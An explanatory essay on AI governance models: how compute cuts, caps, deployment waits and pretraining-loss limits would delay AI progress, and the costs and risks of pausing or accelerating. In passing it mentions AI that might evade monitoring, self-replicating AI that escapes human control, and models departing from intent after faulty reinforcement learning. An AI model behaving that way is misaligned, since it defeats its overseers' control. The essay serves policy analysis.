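A tenfold cut in the compute a company uses to improve its AI models would slow progress by a factor of about six, according to a 2026 estimate based on the AI Futures Model, a computer model from the forecasting group AI Futures Project. The estimate's 80 per cent interval is 3.5 to 8. The cut applies equally to experiments, AI research assistants and final training runs.

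In this estimate, a company's capability, E, grows each year by T × S, where T is the computing it does for training and S is its software efficiency, or how much each operation achieves with current methods. A cut lowers T from then on, but the company keeps the models it has already trained. Dividing E by ten would exaggerate the slowdown, because it would treat the company as having lost the best of those models. Some other models of AI progress understate the slowdown, because they apply each new method to all past training, as if old training runs improved whenever methods did. They imply that the cut would slow progress by half at most.

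Software efficiency follows the research law:

growth rate of S = R ÷ S^β

Research effort, R, depends on compute with an elasticity of α (alpha), so dividing compute by k divides R by k^α. Here α includes any loss from duplicated work, which was part of λ in the earlier version of the law.

The pace of progress is the growth rate of E, which is T × S ÷ E. When T falls to a tenth, so does the pace. But software is still improving faster than that, which gradually raises the pace again until E and S grow at the same rate:

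T × S ÷ E = R ÷ S^β

Rearranging gives S^(1+β) = R × E ÷ T. Now compare the company with an identical one that kept its compute, at the point where each reaches the same E. The cut divided R by k^α and T by k, so S must be higher by a factor of k^((1−α)/(1+β)), because the slower company has had longer to improve its methods. It progresses more slowly partly because it has lost research effort and partly because it has already used up more of the easy ideas. Together these give:

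slowdown = k^((α+β)/(1+β))

Setting α to 0.5 and β to 1.25 reproduces the estimate. A tenfold cut in hardware divides research effort by 3.2. At any given level of capability, the company's software is 1.67 times as good as it would have been without the cut, and finding the harder ideas this requires slows research by a further factor of 1.9, for a total slowdown of a factor of 6.0. These figures are consistent because a tenth of the hardware, running for six times as long with software 1.67 times as good, produces the same capability.

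If ideas never got harder to find, the slowdown would be only 3.2-fold, and if they got harder extremely fast, it would approach tenfold. Most of the uncertainty comes from the current rate of software progress, which companies mostly keep secret. The figure for how research responds to compute comes from polling AI researchers.

Progress should respond more strongly to changes in compute as AI takes over research, because compute will then run the researchers as well as the experiments. If experiments contribute 0.5 to α and extra AI workers add 0.25, a tenfold cut in compute makes progress 7.7 times slower. The simulations show a smaller change in the same direction. A cut two years before AI can take over a company's programming slows progress by a factor of about five instead of six.

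The estimate compares the cut with frozen compute rather than with today's rapid growth, and a freeze is already a large slowdown. Suppose growth in compute directly supplies half of AI progress, better algorithms supply the other half, and half of the progress in algorithms depends on growth in compute. Stopping that growth would then leave a quarter of the old pace. In one run of the AI Futures Model, freezing compute at the start of 2027 delays AI that can take over programming from 2030 to 2039. This gives the same ratio, since the wait from 2027 grows from about three years to about twelve.

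### What a tenfold increase would do

In the formula, a tenfold increase exactly reverses a tenfold cut. The pace jumps tenfold at first and then settles at six times what it was.

This symmetry assumes that α is the same whether compute is scarce or plentiful, and that assumption is the one most likely to fail. The person who made the estimate concedes that it might not hold today over a tenfold range. If compute is a bottleneck, for example, α falls as compute becomes more plentiful. In the table, β is still 1.25, but research effort depends on compute and labour in equal weights, as in the earlier examples of substitution.

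| Elasticity of substitution between compute and labour | Ten times the compute | A tenth of the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.6 times faster | 10 times slower |
| 0.5 | 4.7 times faster | 7.7 times slower |
| 1 (constant α) | 6 times faster | 6 times slower |
| 2 | 6.9 times faster | 5.2 times slower |

The difference between speeding up and slowing down is smaller for AI progress as a whole than for research effort alone, because a company can use extra chips to train its models for longer even when they add nothing to research. Uncertainty about substitution therefore matters less here than in the search for better algorithms, but a large cut could still have nearly three times the effect of a large increase.

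*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* makes a similar comparison for researchers. It imagines an AI company with normal compute but a fifth of the usual staff, who also work 50 times more slowly. It argues that anyone who expects this company to make much less progress should expect a company with a huge number of fast AI researchers to make correspondingly more. This is another form of Grace's challenge, and the essay allows that some asymmetries could break the correspondence.

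A shortage of compute could limit how much AI progress speeds up. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses an elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute of about 0.83. At that value, if compute is fixed, unlimited research labour would speed up software progress at most about 30 times, while removing all labour would stop it.

### Caps, waiting periods and a late start

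The AI Futures Project has also estimated the effects of measures that companies have adopted or might adopt. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Lifland, 2026) covers Anthropic's two delays and the longer wait that Amodei wants the law to require. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) covers a cap on the share of compute that a company may use to make its models more capable. It estimates how much the cap would delay the intelligence explosion, the very rapid progress that Larsen and Dean expect once AI improves itself.

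| Measure | Projected delay |
|---|---|
| Starting pretraining six weeks late | 2–3 days for dangerous abilities |
| 14-day wait before using a new model for AI research | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research, 4 weeks for nearly all white-collar work |
| 60–90-day wait | About 2 months for AI research, 3.5–5 months for white-collar work |
| 15 per cent cap on compute for capabilities research | About a year for the intelligence explosion |

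The late start has so little effect because research continues in the meantime, and pretraining then uses better methods than it would have used in November. The main loss is the help that the new AI model would have given its developers. With a delay of two or three days out of 42, about 94 per cent of the missing progress accumulates as an overhang, close to the largest in the earlier examples. Lifland thinks his model slightly underestimates the delay. The new AI model may also come out the full six weeks late, even if later ones are hardly delayed.

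A waiting period has more effect because it applies to every new model. If researchers always work with assistants at least 14 days old, the company is about 14 days behind by the time AI can fully automate its research, and about 28 days behind by the time AI can do nearly all white-collar work. Häggström arrived at 84 days by assuming that the company would lose all 14 days with each of six generations, but people and older models keep working during each wait.

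These projections are medians of wide distributions. The projection for the longer wait also generously assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. A company that already uses each new model as soon as it is ready can't speed up progress by shortening the wait, because it has none.

The proposed cap relies on auditors to check how each company divides its compute. In Larsen and Dean's example, capabilities research falls from 64 to 19 per cent of the total, while the share that serves customers rises from 19 to 51 per cent. Much of the remainder goes to safeguards and safety research. Customers pay for the compute that serves them, so the cap may cost the company much less than leaving chips idle.

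The formula for a tenfold cut gives a rough check on the projected year. Going from 64 to 15 per cent is a 4.3-fold cut, which makes progress about three times slower, so progress that would have taken six months takes a year and a half. But officials would have to keep lowering the cap, because once the company's total compute has grown 4.3-fold, 15 per cent of it is as much as 64 per cent was before.

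Reallocating existing compute can slow a company's AI progress much more than it can speed it up. Raising the share of compute used for capabilities research from 64 to 100 per cent would make progress only about 1.4 times faster, and the company would have to stop serving customers.

In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, the forum users elifland and romeo (2026) find caps on R&D compute about as good as waiting periods before deployment, or slightly better, and would ideally combine them. A cap slows research immediately, while more of the benefit of a waiting period comes in the long run. One likely reason is that a fixed wait holds back more progress when models improve faster. If the pace doubles, a 60-day wait holds back progress that would previously have taken four months.

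All these projections come from people associated with one group, and Lifland writes that the group wants AI research and development paused as soon as possible. The projections share many assumptions, so they don't confirm each other. The ranking of the measures is more believable than the exact delays, because it follows from how much of the work each measure stops and for how long.

### If compute grows more slowly

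A milder change would only slow the growth of compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) predicts how this would affect METR's time horizon, which is the length of software task that an AI agent can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a person. At 50 per cent reliability, the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, while compute also grew at a steady rate.

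In their model, the horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms, and algorithms improve by the research law with compute as the only input. After a while the law settles down to:

growth rate of algorithms = (λ ÷ β) × growth rate of compute for experiments

Growth in both parts of the product is then proportional to growth in compute, so halving or doubling compute growth would do the same to growth in the horizon. If companies kept hiring as before, halving compute growth would cut the horizon's growth by about 45 per cent instead of 50.

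Whitfill and colleagues tested part of this on Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two families of open models whose developers used much the same methods at several sizes. The horizon rose with compute at a similar rate in both families, but they consider this evidence limited. They then projected progress using OpenAI's forecast of its spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. On that forecast, an AI that can do month-long tasks with 50 per cent reliability arrives in 2033, instead of 2029 as the old trend implies. At 80 per cent reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder goals are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens in the slow years.

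Permanently slowing the growth of compute therefore delays AI by more and more over time, while a single cut in compute causes a delay that levels off. Suppose compute normally grows fourfold a year. After a single tenfold cut, it would take about 1.7 years to regain its old level, and in this model AI would eventually settle about 1.7 years behind its old trend.

Whitfill and colleagues assume that labour, whether from people or AI, never limits the search for better algorithms. This rules out AI improving itself through software alone, and they acknowledge that their forecast would fail once that began. AI's contribution to research at Anthropic makes the assumption harder to defend than it was in 2025. If AI workers can drive progress without much more compute, slower growth in compute will delay AI by less than they forecast.

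### What should a limit measure?

Limits on compute restrict an input to AI development. OpenAI's chief scientist would instead base limits partly on pretraining loss, which is a result of that development. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that this loss measures progress in predicting text and that such progress underlies most other progress in AI. For each piece of text, the loss is −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the piece that came next. The model's loss is the average over many pieces, and lower is better. With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.69 means the model typically gave the right piece a probability of one in two.

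According to details quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), Pachocki expects new transformative abilities when OpenAI's loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. Companies might be allowed to cross an agreed limit if, for example, there were a successor to today's practice of monitoring a model by reading its written reasoning.

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is seven times as fast. OpenAI would take 11 months to cross Pachocki's range at the old rate and seven weeks at the new one.

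This doesn't mean that AI is improving seven times as fast, because models also improved greatly while the loss was barely falling. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that pretraining changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. He concludes that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from later stages of training.

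Kaplan's reply for Anthropic centred on the same problem. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures he used, which combine OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

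A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. The difference comes from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise tasks and get feedback on their results. Anthropic's models show the same pattern. Three versions of Claude Sonnet scored 130, 133 and 140 at nearly identical losses.

A limit on pretraining might also push more work into reinforcement learning, much as the Montreal Protocol pushed chemists towards substitutes for CFCs. Kaplan thinks this could make models more likely to depart from what people intend, according to *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网. Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments for reinforcement learning, and it has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

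Companies could also cheat on a limit on pre-training perplexity. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. It gives a probability of zero to any text containing one, so its loss is infinite. Auditors would notice this trick, but they might miss subtler ones.

Comparing companies' models is also difficult because the companies divide text into pieces differently. If two models predict a word equally well, each with a total loss of 1.2, the one that treats the word as one piece has a loss of 1.2 per piece, and the one that splits it in two has a loss of 0.6 per piece. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses many more pieces per word than OpenAI, so its models would look closer to a common limit than they are. Measuring loss per character on a shared set of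 texts would remove most of this problem.

Larsen and colleagues still think a limit on loss would be better than nothing. But they suspect that today's pretrained models may already be good enough for reinforcement learning alone to produce an AI that can automate AI research. Unused pretraining methods would also accumulate under the limit, and any company that broke the limit could use them immediately.

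Kaplan would also track how capable the finished model is, whether it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These are closer to what people fear, but a company can measure the first two only after training the model, while inspectors can count chips beforehand.

### Do better algorithms make compute limits useless?

Kaplan's reply is also relevant to limits on compute, because he wrote that better algorithms have contributed more than extra compute to the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. President Biden's 2023 order required reports on models trained with more than that, so it would not have applied to those Claude models.

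Algorithmic progress is a serious problem for any fixed limit on the size of a training run. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that it reduces the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of about 3.5 a year, though their data are compatible with anything from 2 to 37. At 3.5, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 8 × 10^24 in two years. A limit would have to fall just as fast to keep blocking it.

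But compute can be essential to progress even if it explains little of the recent growth. Suppose a company's training compute stayed constant while its software efficiency rose tenfold a year. Software would account for all the growth in capability, but cutting the compute to a tenth would still slow the company down, because better methods make each operation more useful but don't remove the need for computation. In the formula, cutting only the compute for training makes progress 3.6 times slower, and cutting only the compute for research makes it 1.7 times slower, if the company can't move compute between the two.

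Companies also need compute to find better algorithms, and Kaplan himself calls it perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Some algorithms help much more in large training runs than in small ones. An earlier study estimated that better algorithms had made pretraining 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested the main innovations on small models and could account for less than a tenfold gain.

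Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes a hypothetical method that improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10^20 operations and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10^25. If methods work this way, some apparent progress in algorithms would depend on growth in compute, so limiting compute would slow that progress too. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats this as moderate evidence that limiting algorithms without limiting compute would fail. Davidson thinks this distorts companies' own figures only slightly, because they probably measure their progress every few months, before compute has grown much.

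So Kaplan's claim weakens the case for limiting single training runs much more than the case for capping all the compute a company uses for development, because the overall cap also restricts the search for better algorithms.

Better data could weaken such a cap even more. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using methods and public data from different years between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, compared with 3.7 times for better models. Their runs used at most 10^19 operations, a ten-millionth of 10^26, so the balance may be different at the frontier. But companies can pay people to write and check training material without using much compute, and the more progress depends on such material, the less a cap on compute will slow it.

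## What would follow if one direction were harder than the other?

If AI is harder to slow down than to speed up, or becomes harder to slow as algorithms and data improve, accelerating it now is riskier than it looks, because people may be unable to slow it later. If a stopped technology is hard to restart, a careless halt is the more serious mistake. But we can't determine which pace is best just from how easy it is to change.

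### An accelerator without a brake

Suppose speeding up a technology brings a gain of 2, in any unit. The technology has a 5 per cent chance of proving dangerous, in which case it causes a loss of 100 unless a brake (some way of stopping it in time) works. If the brake works with probability q, the expected loss is 0.05 × (1 − q) × 100, or 5 × (1 − q).

| Chance that the brake works | Expected loss | Gain minus expected loss |
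|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | +1.5 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 4 | −2 |

Whether a given acceleration is right depends on how good the brake is. In an example with invented numbers, improving the brake from 0.2 to 0.9 is worth 3.5, more than the acceleration itself. The example includes only harm that wouldn't have happened without the acceleration.

*The Closing Window* (Peter Barnett, 2026) examines how governments could lose the ability to slow or stop AI development. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, and is not the Matthew Barnett who works at Mechanize. He starts from a plan for countries to ban training runs above a set amount of compute, move large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, restrict research that would undermine the limit, and check each other's compliance. He then lists 15 developments that would make this plan harder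 or impossible.

| How hard it is to reverse | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Better algorithms; new kinds of AI that need far less training compute; training a catastrophically dangerous model; releasing one; releasing AI that can run and copy itself without people |
| Difficult | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new ones; training spread across many small sites; failed limits on research; society's dependence on AI; changes in world politics |
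| Reversible | Tricks that defeat chip monitoring; AI companies' influence; countries refusing inspections; weak enforcement |

Restraint is much easier before a dangerous model exists than afterwards. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a few chips can run the finished model. The largest open models take up only about a terabyte, and no company can yet prove to a rival government that it has deleted every copy.

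Better algorithms weaken the brake more gradually. At the lowest rate Peter Barnett cites, efficiency triples each year, and a model that takes 10,000 chips to train today would need only ten after a little over six years. At the highest rate, a 60-fold gain each year, the same reduction would take less than two years.

Many of the political obstacles that sceptics of restraint mention are reversible, such as a government's opposition to inspections, whereas the publication of an algorithm can't be undone. Progress may also make an existing agreement harder to keep. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause in which a rival needs 12 months to catch up with the leader at the start, but less than six after two years of full compliance.

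Peter Barnett recommends steps that would keep it possible to slow AI development later without slowing it now. Governments would track chips, keep chip production in few places, pay for research on monitoring, and require companies to report what their models can do. The United States and China would also start exchanging information. He wants governments to act early because nobody knows where the point of no return is. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, call the ability to halt development an "Off Switch" and argue that even people who don't want a halt should want that ability.

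These steps require little sacrifice compared with a halt, but they aren't neutral. MIRI favours a halt, and an off switch makes any halt more likely, including a mistaken one. A government could also misuse the monitoring. Some of the steps may backfire. Limiting sales of chip-making equipment, for example, concentrates production now but gives rivals a reason to build their own. Not every trend makes restraint harder, however. Peter Barnett accepts that lost jobs or misuse of AI could reduce public support for developing it.

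### How fast to go when nobody can go back

People learn about a technology by building it and also by waiting, since some side effects take years to appear. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a company that decides in each period how far to scale up a technology. They assume that nobody can reverse the scaling. More of the technology is either better or worse for society, and nobody is sure which. The company knows at least as much as the regulator, but it may gain more than society does from success or suffer less from harm.

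An invented example shows how much this assumption matters. A technology has a 90 per cent chance of being good, with a benefit of 1 a year per unit of scale, and a 10 per cent chance of being bad, with a harm of 5 a year per unit. After a year, everyone learns which it is. The company can expand to ten units immediately, or a regulator can limit it to two for the first year. The table shows the expected total over ten years.

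| Situation | Ten units at once | Two units for the first year |
|---|---|---|
| People can scale back down | 85 | 81.8 |
| Nobody can scale back down | 40 | 72.8 |
| Nobody can scale back down, and the year teaches nothing | 40 | 36.8 |

Going fast is slightly better if people can scale back down. If they can't, a slow first year nearly doubles the expected value, provided they learn something from that year.

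Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an adaptive speed limit. The regulator works out how fast it would scale up the technology itself, given what it knows, then forbids the company to go faster and adjusts the limit as it learns more. The paper's first theorem is that no other rule, including any tax, gives society a better result in the worst case over what the company might privately know and how keen it might be to scale up. The company may choose to go slower than the limit. Since it is keener than society, it will do so only if it thinks waiting is worthwhile, and society then benefits too.

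The second theorem applies when the technology has a finite number of possible levels. In that case, of all the rules with this guarantee, the adaptive speed limit is the only one the regulator will never have reason to replace later, so it works even if the regulator can't commit to a rule in advance.

Koh and Sanguanmoo acknowledge that their theorems don't establish where the limit should be, who should set it or how to enforce it. Their model has one company, no foreign rivals and a penalty so large that the company never breaks the rule. It therefore assumes that governments have the power to restrain, which Peter Barnett fears they will lose. Koh and Sanguanmoo also think the 2023 call for a six-month pause looks premature in hindsight, because stronger models had not caused significant harm and people had learned a great deal from them.

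Learning by building is much less attractive when a single mistake can do lasting damage. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, gives the example of Castle Bravo, a 1954 American hydrogen bomb test. The bomb's designers expected a blast of 6 megatons and got 15, and the fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation.

### When a halt is hard to undo

A pause can also be hard to reverse. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) lists ways a pause could backfire, including that a brief moratorium "calcifies into a de facto permaban". The American ban on supersonic flight over land lasted half a century, and even advocates of nuclear power don't expect it to recover all the progress it lost.

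The brake example can be reversed by supposing that a pause might become permanent. Say the pause brings a gain of 2 through better safety, the technology has a 95 per cent chance of turning out safe, and losing a safe technology for ever is a loss of 100. If people manage to restart it with probability r, the expected loss is 0.95 × (1 − r) × 100, or 95 × (1 − r). The pause is worthwhile only if r is above about 98 per cent, whereas the brake had to work only 60 per cent of the time. The restart has to be more reliable because the technology is probably safe, so people will probably need to restart it.

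This result depends on the assumption that permanently losing a good technology is as bad as a catastrophe. If that loss is 20 instead of 100, r only has to be above about 89 per cent. A halt that lasts ten years too long would be a smaller loss still.

Someone who worries mainly that research will be hard to restart should want a pause to have a clear purpose and stated conditions for ending it, and research teams to stay together in the meantime. The 1974 halt to some genetic engineering experiments was roughly like this. But making a restart easier also weakens the restraint. For example, a pause with a fixed end date will end then even if the danger remains.

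Where vetoes protect existing law, it is hard both to ban a technology and to lift the ban later. Governments could reduce both problems by agreeing in advance on what evidence would lead them to tighten or loosen a limit.

### Applying one standard to both directions

If speeding up and slowing down are about equally easy, it is inconsistent to claim that subsidies have large effects but restrictions are futile. On the earlier estimates, spending 10 per cent more brings a goal ten years away about five months closer, and spending 10 per cent less delays it by nearly six months. Someone who thinks the speedup is worth paying for therefore can't dismiss the delay as negligible.

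Supporters of restraint have to be consistent too. If limits on compute slow AI down, new chip factories speed it up, and so does a safety-minded developer that buys more chips. That developer also can't claim both that its research is vital to progress and that stopping would change nothing because rivals would do the same work.

The comparison has to involve the same method and the same people, though. A leading company may be able to speed up a field on its own but need its rivals' agreement to slow it down, so it could consistently believe that it can do the first alone but not the second.

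If speeding up and slowing down were equally easy, people could correct a wrong pace, but they couldn't undo its consequences. For example, slowing down wouldn't remove a dangerous model that a company had already trained, and speeding up after an unnecessary delay wouldn't bring back people who had died waiting for a cure.

### Could faster progress mean less total risk?

Restraint could be a mistake even if it were easy. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, study the risk of an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare. In their simplest model, the yearly hazard depends only on the level of technology, A:

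total risk = the sum, over all levels A, of (hazard at A × time spent at A)

The probability of survival is e^(−total risk). Faster development leaves less time at each level, so it reduces the total.

Suppose that humanity must pass through a dangerous stage of technology that takes 50 years and carries a 0.2 per cent risk of catastrophe each year. The total risk is 0.1, so the chance of survival is about 90 per cent. At twice the pace, the stage takes 25 years and the chance rises to 95 per cent. At half the pace, it falls to 82 per cent. Stopping permanently partway through would eventually make a catastrophe certain. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example, a leap forward of ten years raises the chance of survival by 0.7 percentage points, from about 65 per cent.

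They then add a government that can give up some consumption for safety. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so a sensible government spends more on safety. The hazard may then rise before it falls, and faster growth brings the safer period sooner.

The result changes if the danger comes from making new discoveries instead of living with old ones. Suppose the hazard is proportional to the pace of progress raised to a power ζ. The time spent at each level of technology is inversely proportional to the pace, so the total risk is proportional to pace^(ζ − 1). If ζ is 1, each discovery carries the same risk however quickly it comes, so pace doesn't affect the total. If ζ is 2, doubling the pace doubles the risk. If a government responds well to danger, faster progress can be safer than slower progress even for some values of ζ above 1. In a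 later version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the least risk is typically above zero and may easily be high.

In slides from January 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner set out what someone must believe to favour faster AI on these grounds: that AI speeds up technology in all fields, that the hazard does not rise much more than in proportion to the pace, and that policymakers balance safety against consumption well. The last belief looks doubtful in a country whose Senate has yet to pass an AI safety law, though policymakers may do better later.

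The model also assumes that everything relevant to safety speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which protective measures improve only with the passage of time, so speeding up the rest of technology makes a catastrophe certain. AI resembles this example if laws and safety research take years no matter how fast the models improve. Trammell and Aschenbrenner add that their result doesn't apply to rules about how people use AI, or to slowing particular kinds of AI development. The result is therefore a much better argument against permanent stagnation than against slowing frontier AI for a year or two.

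### What does a year of delay cost?

Longtermists, who give great weight to the far future, often answer advocates of acceleration with Nick Bostrom's argument in *Astronomical Waste*. The future could contain more than 10^23 lives, so even a tiny reduction in the chance of extinction outweighs any benefit of reaching that future sooner.

Matthew Barnett of Mechanize thinks this argument works for asteroids but not for AI. An asteroid could end intelligent life on Earth, but AI systems that destroyed humanity would presumably survive and might spread through space. He thinks this would be a disaster for the eight billion people alive today, but not the loss of the whole future. He also doubts that anyone can predict what a policy will do over billions of years. So he would weigh the people AI might kill against the people it might save through faster medical and economic progress. He would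 accept a year's delay that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a decade's delay that cut it by one point.

His way of counting implies a break-even point. Bostrom puts deaths from all causes at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year. If AI would prevent all of them at once, a year's delay would cost as many lives as 0.8 percentage points of extinction risk for eight billion people. This favours acceleration, because new treatments take years to develop and reach patients. (Barnett's own figure for a decade's delay is nearly a billion deaths, but today's rate gives about 620 million.)

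Many people will reject this way of counting. A world of AI systems without people might have little value, especially if the systems aren't conscious, though Barnett thinks they could be. If the difference between human survival and replacement by AI is permanent, a delay that prevents replacement has a lasting effect, even if no one can predict much else.

Bostrom's 2026 paper also considers only people alive now. He assumes that superintelligence would raise their remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400. If the only choice were to launch it immediately or never, launching would lengthen their lives on average as long as the chance that it killed everyone was below 97 per cent. But when waiting makes AI safer, the best choice in his models is often to delay by months or a few years.

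Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the broadly accelerationist position of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* abhorrent in present circumstances. A reader of the forum version complained that the calculation leaves out almost every moral and practical problem and has close to no relevance for policy. Bostrom replied that he was examining one moral view because it might form part of a more plausible one, and that he doesn't hold it all things considered.

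### Would slowing AI slow safety research too?

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) distinguishes the danger of running existing models, which builds up over time, from the danger of training stronger ones, which depends on how far they advance. Slowing down leaves people exposed to existing models for longer, and it makes stronger models safer only if safety research improves in the meantime.

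Gan's scenario uses judgements from the AI Futures Project. AI goes from automating programming to outdoing top experts at almost everything in 18 months, and the chance of catastrophe without a pause is 75 per cent. He sets the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start lowers this chance to 40 per cent. His formula also gives the chance of catastrophe after a pause if research is less productive and the risk without a pause stays at 75 per cent.

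| Productivity of safety research | Chance of catastrophe with a 12-month pause |
|---|---|
| Gan's value | 40% |
| Half of it | 57% |
| Zero | 76% |

Nobody has measured this productivity, so the table shows only how much depends on it. The starting risk also matters. If the risk were 5 per cent and the pause reduced it in the same proportion, the pause would remove about three percentage points, well above the break-even point of 0.8. If the risk were 1 per cent, the pause would remove about 0.6 points and would not be worthwhile by Matthew Barnett's way of counting. He thinks the risk is very low and that delay would barely reduce it, so his support for acceleration depends more on these beliefs than on his dispute with longtermists.

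He also argues that cars, aeroplanes and anaesthesia became safer mainly through wide use, which revealed problems that engineers then fixed. He thinks a pause would interrupt this process for AI. This is a better objection to stopping the use of AI than to slowing the development of new models, because people can keep finding faults in existing models.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues, by contrast, that if models improve twice as fast, researchers have only half as long to use each generation for safety work before the next one replaces it.

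Safety researchers may learn most from the most advanced models. Bostrom expects a burst of progress once the system that matters exists and researchers can examine it directly, so he often favours moving quickly to that point and then pausing briefly before full release. In Gan's scenario, a late pause is much more dangerous than an early one. Just having the first model carries a risk of catastrophe of about 0.2 per cent a month, while having the last one would carry a 45 per cent risk within a month if nothing improved. Whether to pause early or late depends largely on whether a company can contain a powerful model while studying it.

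### Speeding up protection instead

Another option is to speed up the technologies that protect people without trying to slow the dangerous ones. This is a form of differential technological development, which means trying to change the order in which technologies arrive. Trammell and Aschenbrenner suggest that supporting vaccines while discouraging pathogen engineering may well reduce pandemic risk more than changing the pace of all research would.

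If slowing technological progress is harder than speeding it up, developing protective technology has a practical advantage over restraint, because it relies on speeding progress up and a single funder can pay for it.

Suppose a dangerous capability is ten years away and the defence against it is twelve years away. Speeding up work on the defence by a factor of 1.2 would close the gap, and so would slowing the dangerous work by the same factor. On the earlier assumptions about pay and duplicated work, the faster defence would take roughly 50 per cent more spending. That increase could be affordable in a small field, unless much of the twelve years goes to trials or construction that money can't shorten.

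AI companies could free up compute for more safety research by serving customers less. In one version of the model in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), letting companies cut capabilities research as well lowers the chance of catastrophe by only another 0.91 percentage points. Like Gan's results, this figure depends on the AI Futures Project's judgements.

Defence may not be able to keep up, however. Barnett and Scher are pessimistic about relying on defensive technologies because some weapons, such as biological ones, seem much easier to make than to defend against. A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of Aschenbrenner's early work, raised a related argument from Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, that work on unsafe AI is easier to do in parallel than work on safe AI and benefits more from extra compute. If so, the same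 increase in money and chips would speed up the dangerous work more. If λ were 0.75 for unsafe AI and 0.4 for safe AI, for instance, doubling the effort on both would make the unsafe work 1.68 times as fast and the safe work 1.32 times as fast.

Protective and dangerous research are also hard to separate. A method that makes AI follow instructions more reliably makes it safer, but also more useful to customers, which attracts investment. Matthew Barnett argues that general-purpose AI agents are dangerous for the same reason they are useful, and that specialised medical AI would not bring most of the benefits he hopes for. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the mathematician John von Neumann's view that people would mostly have to muddle through and adapt. He seems to have thought they could still steer technology for a few years, which could be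 quite valuable if powerful AI is close.

Restraint and protection can also support each other, as the Montreal Protocol suggests. Its limits on CFCs encouraged research into substitutes. Similarly, a rule that let AI developers train stronger models only after showing they could monitor them might give developers a reason to pay for better monitoring.
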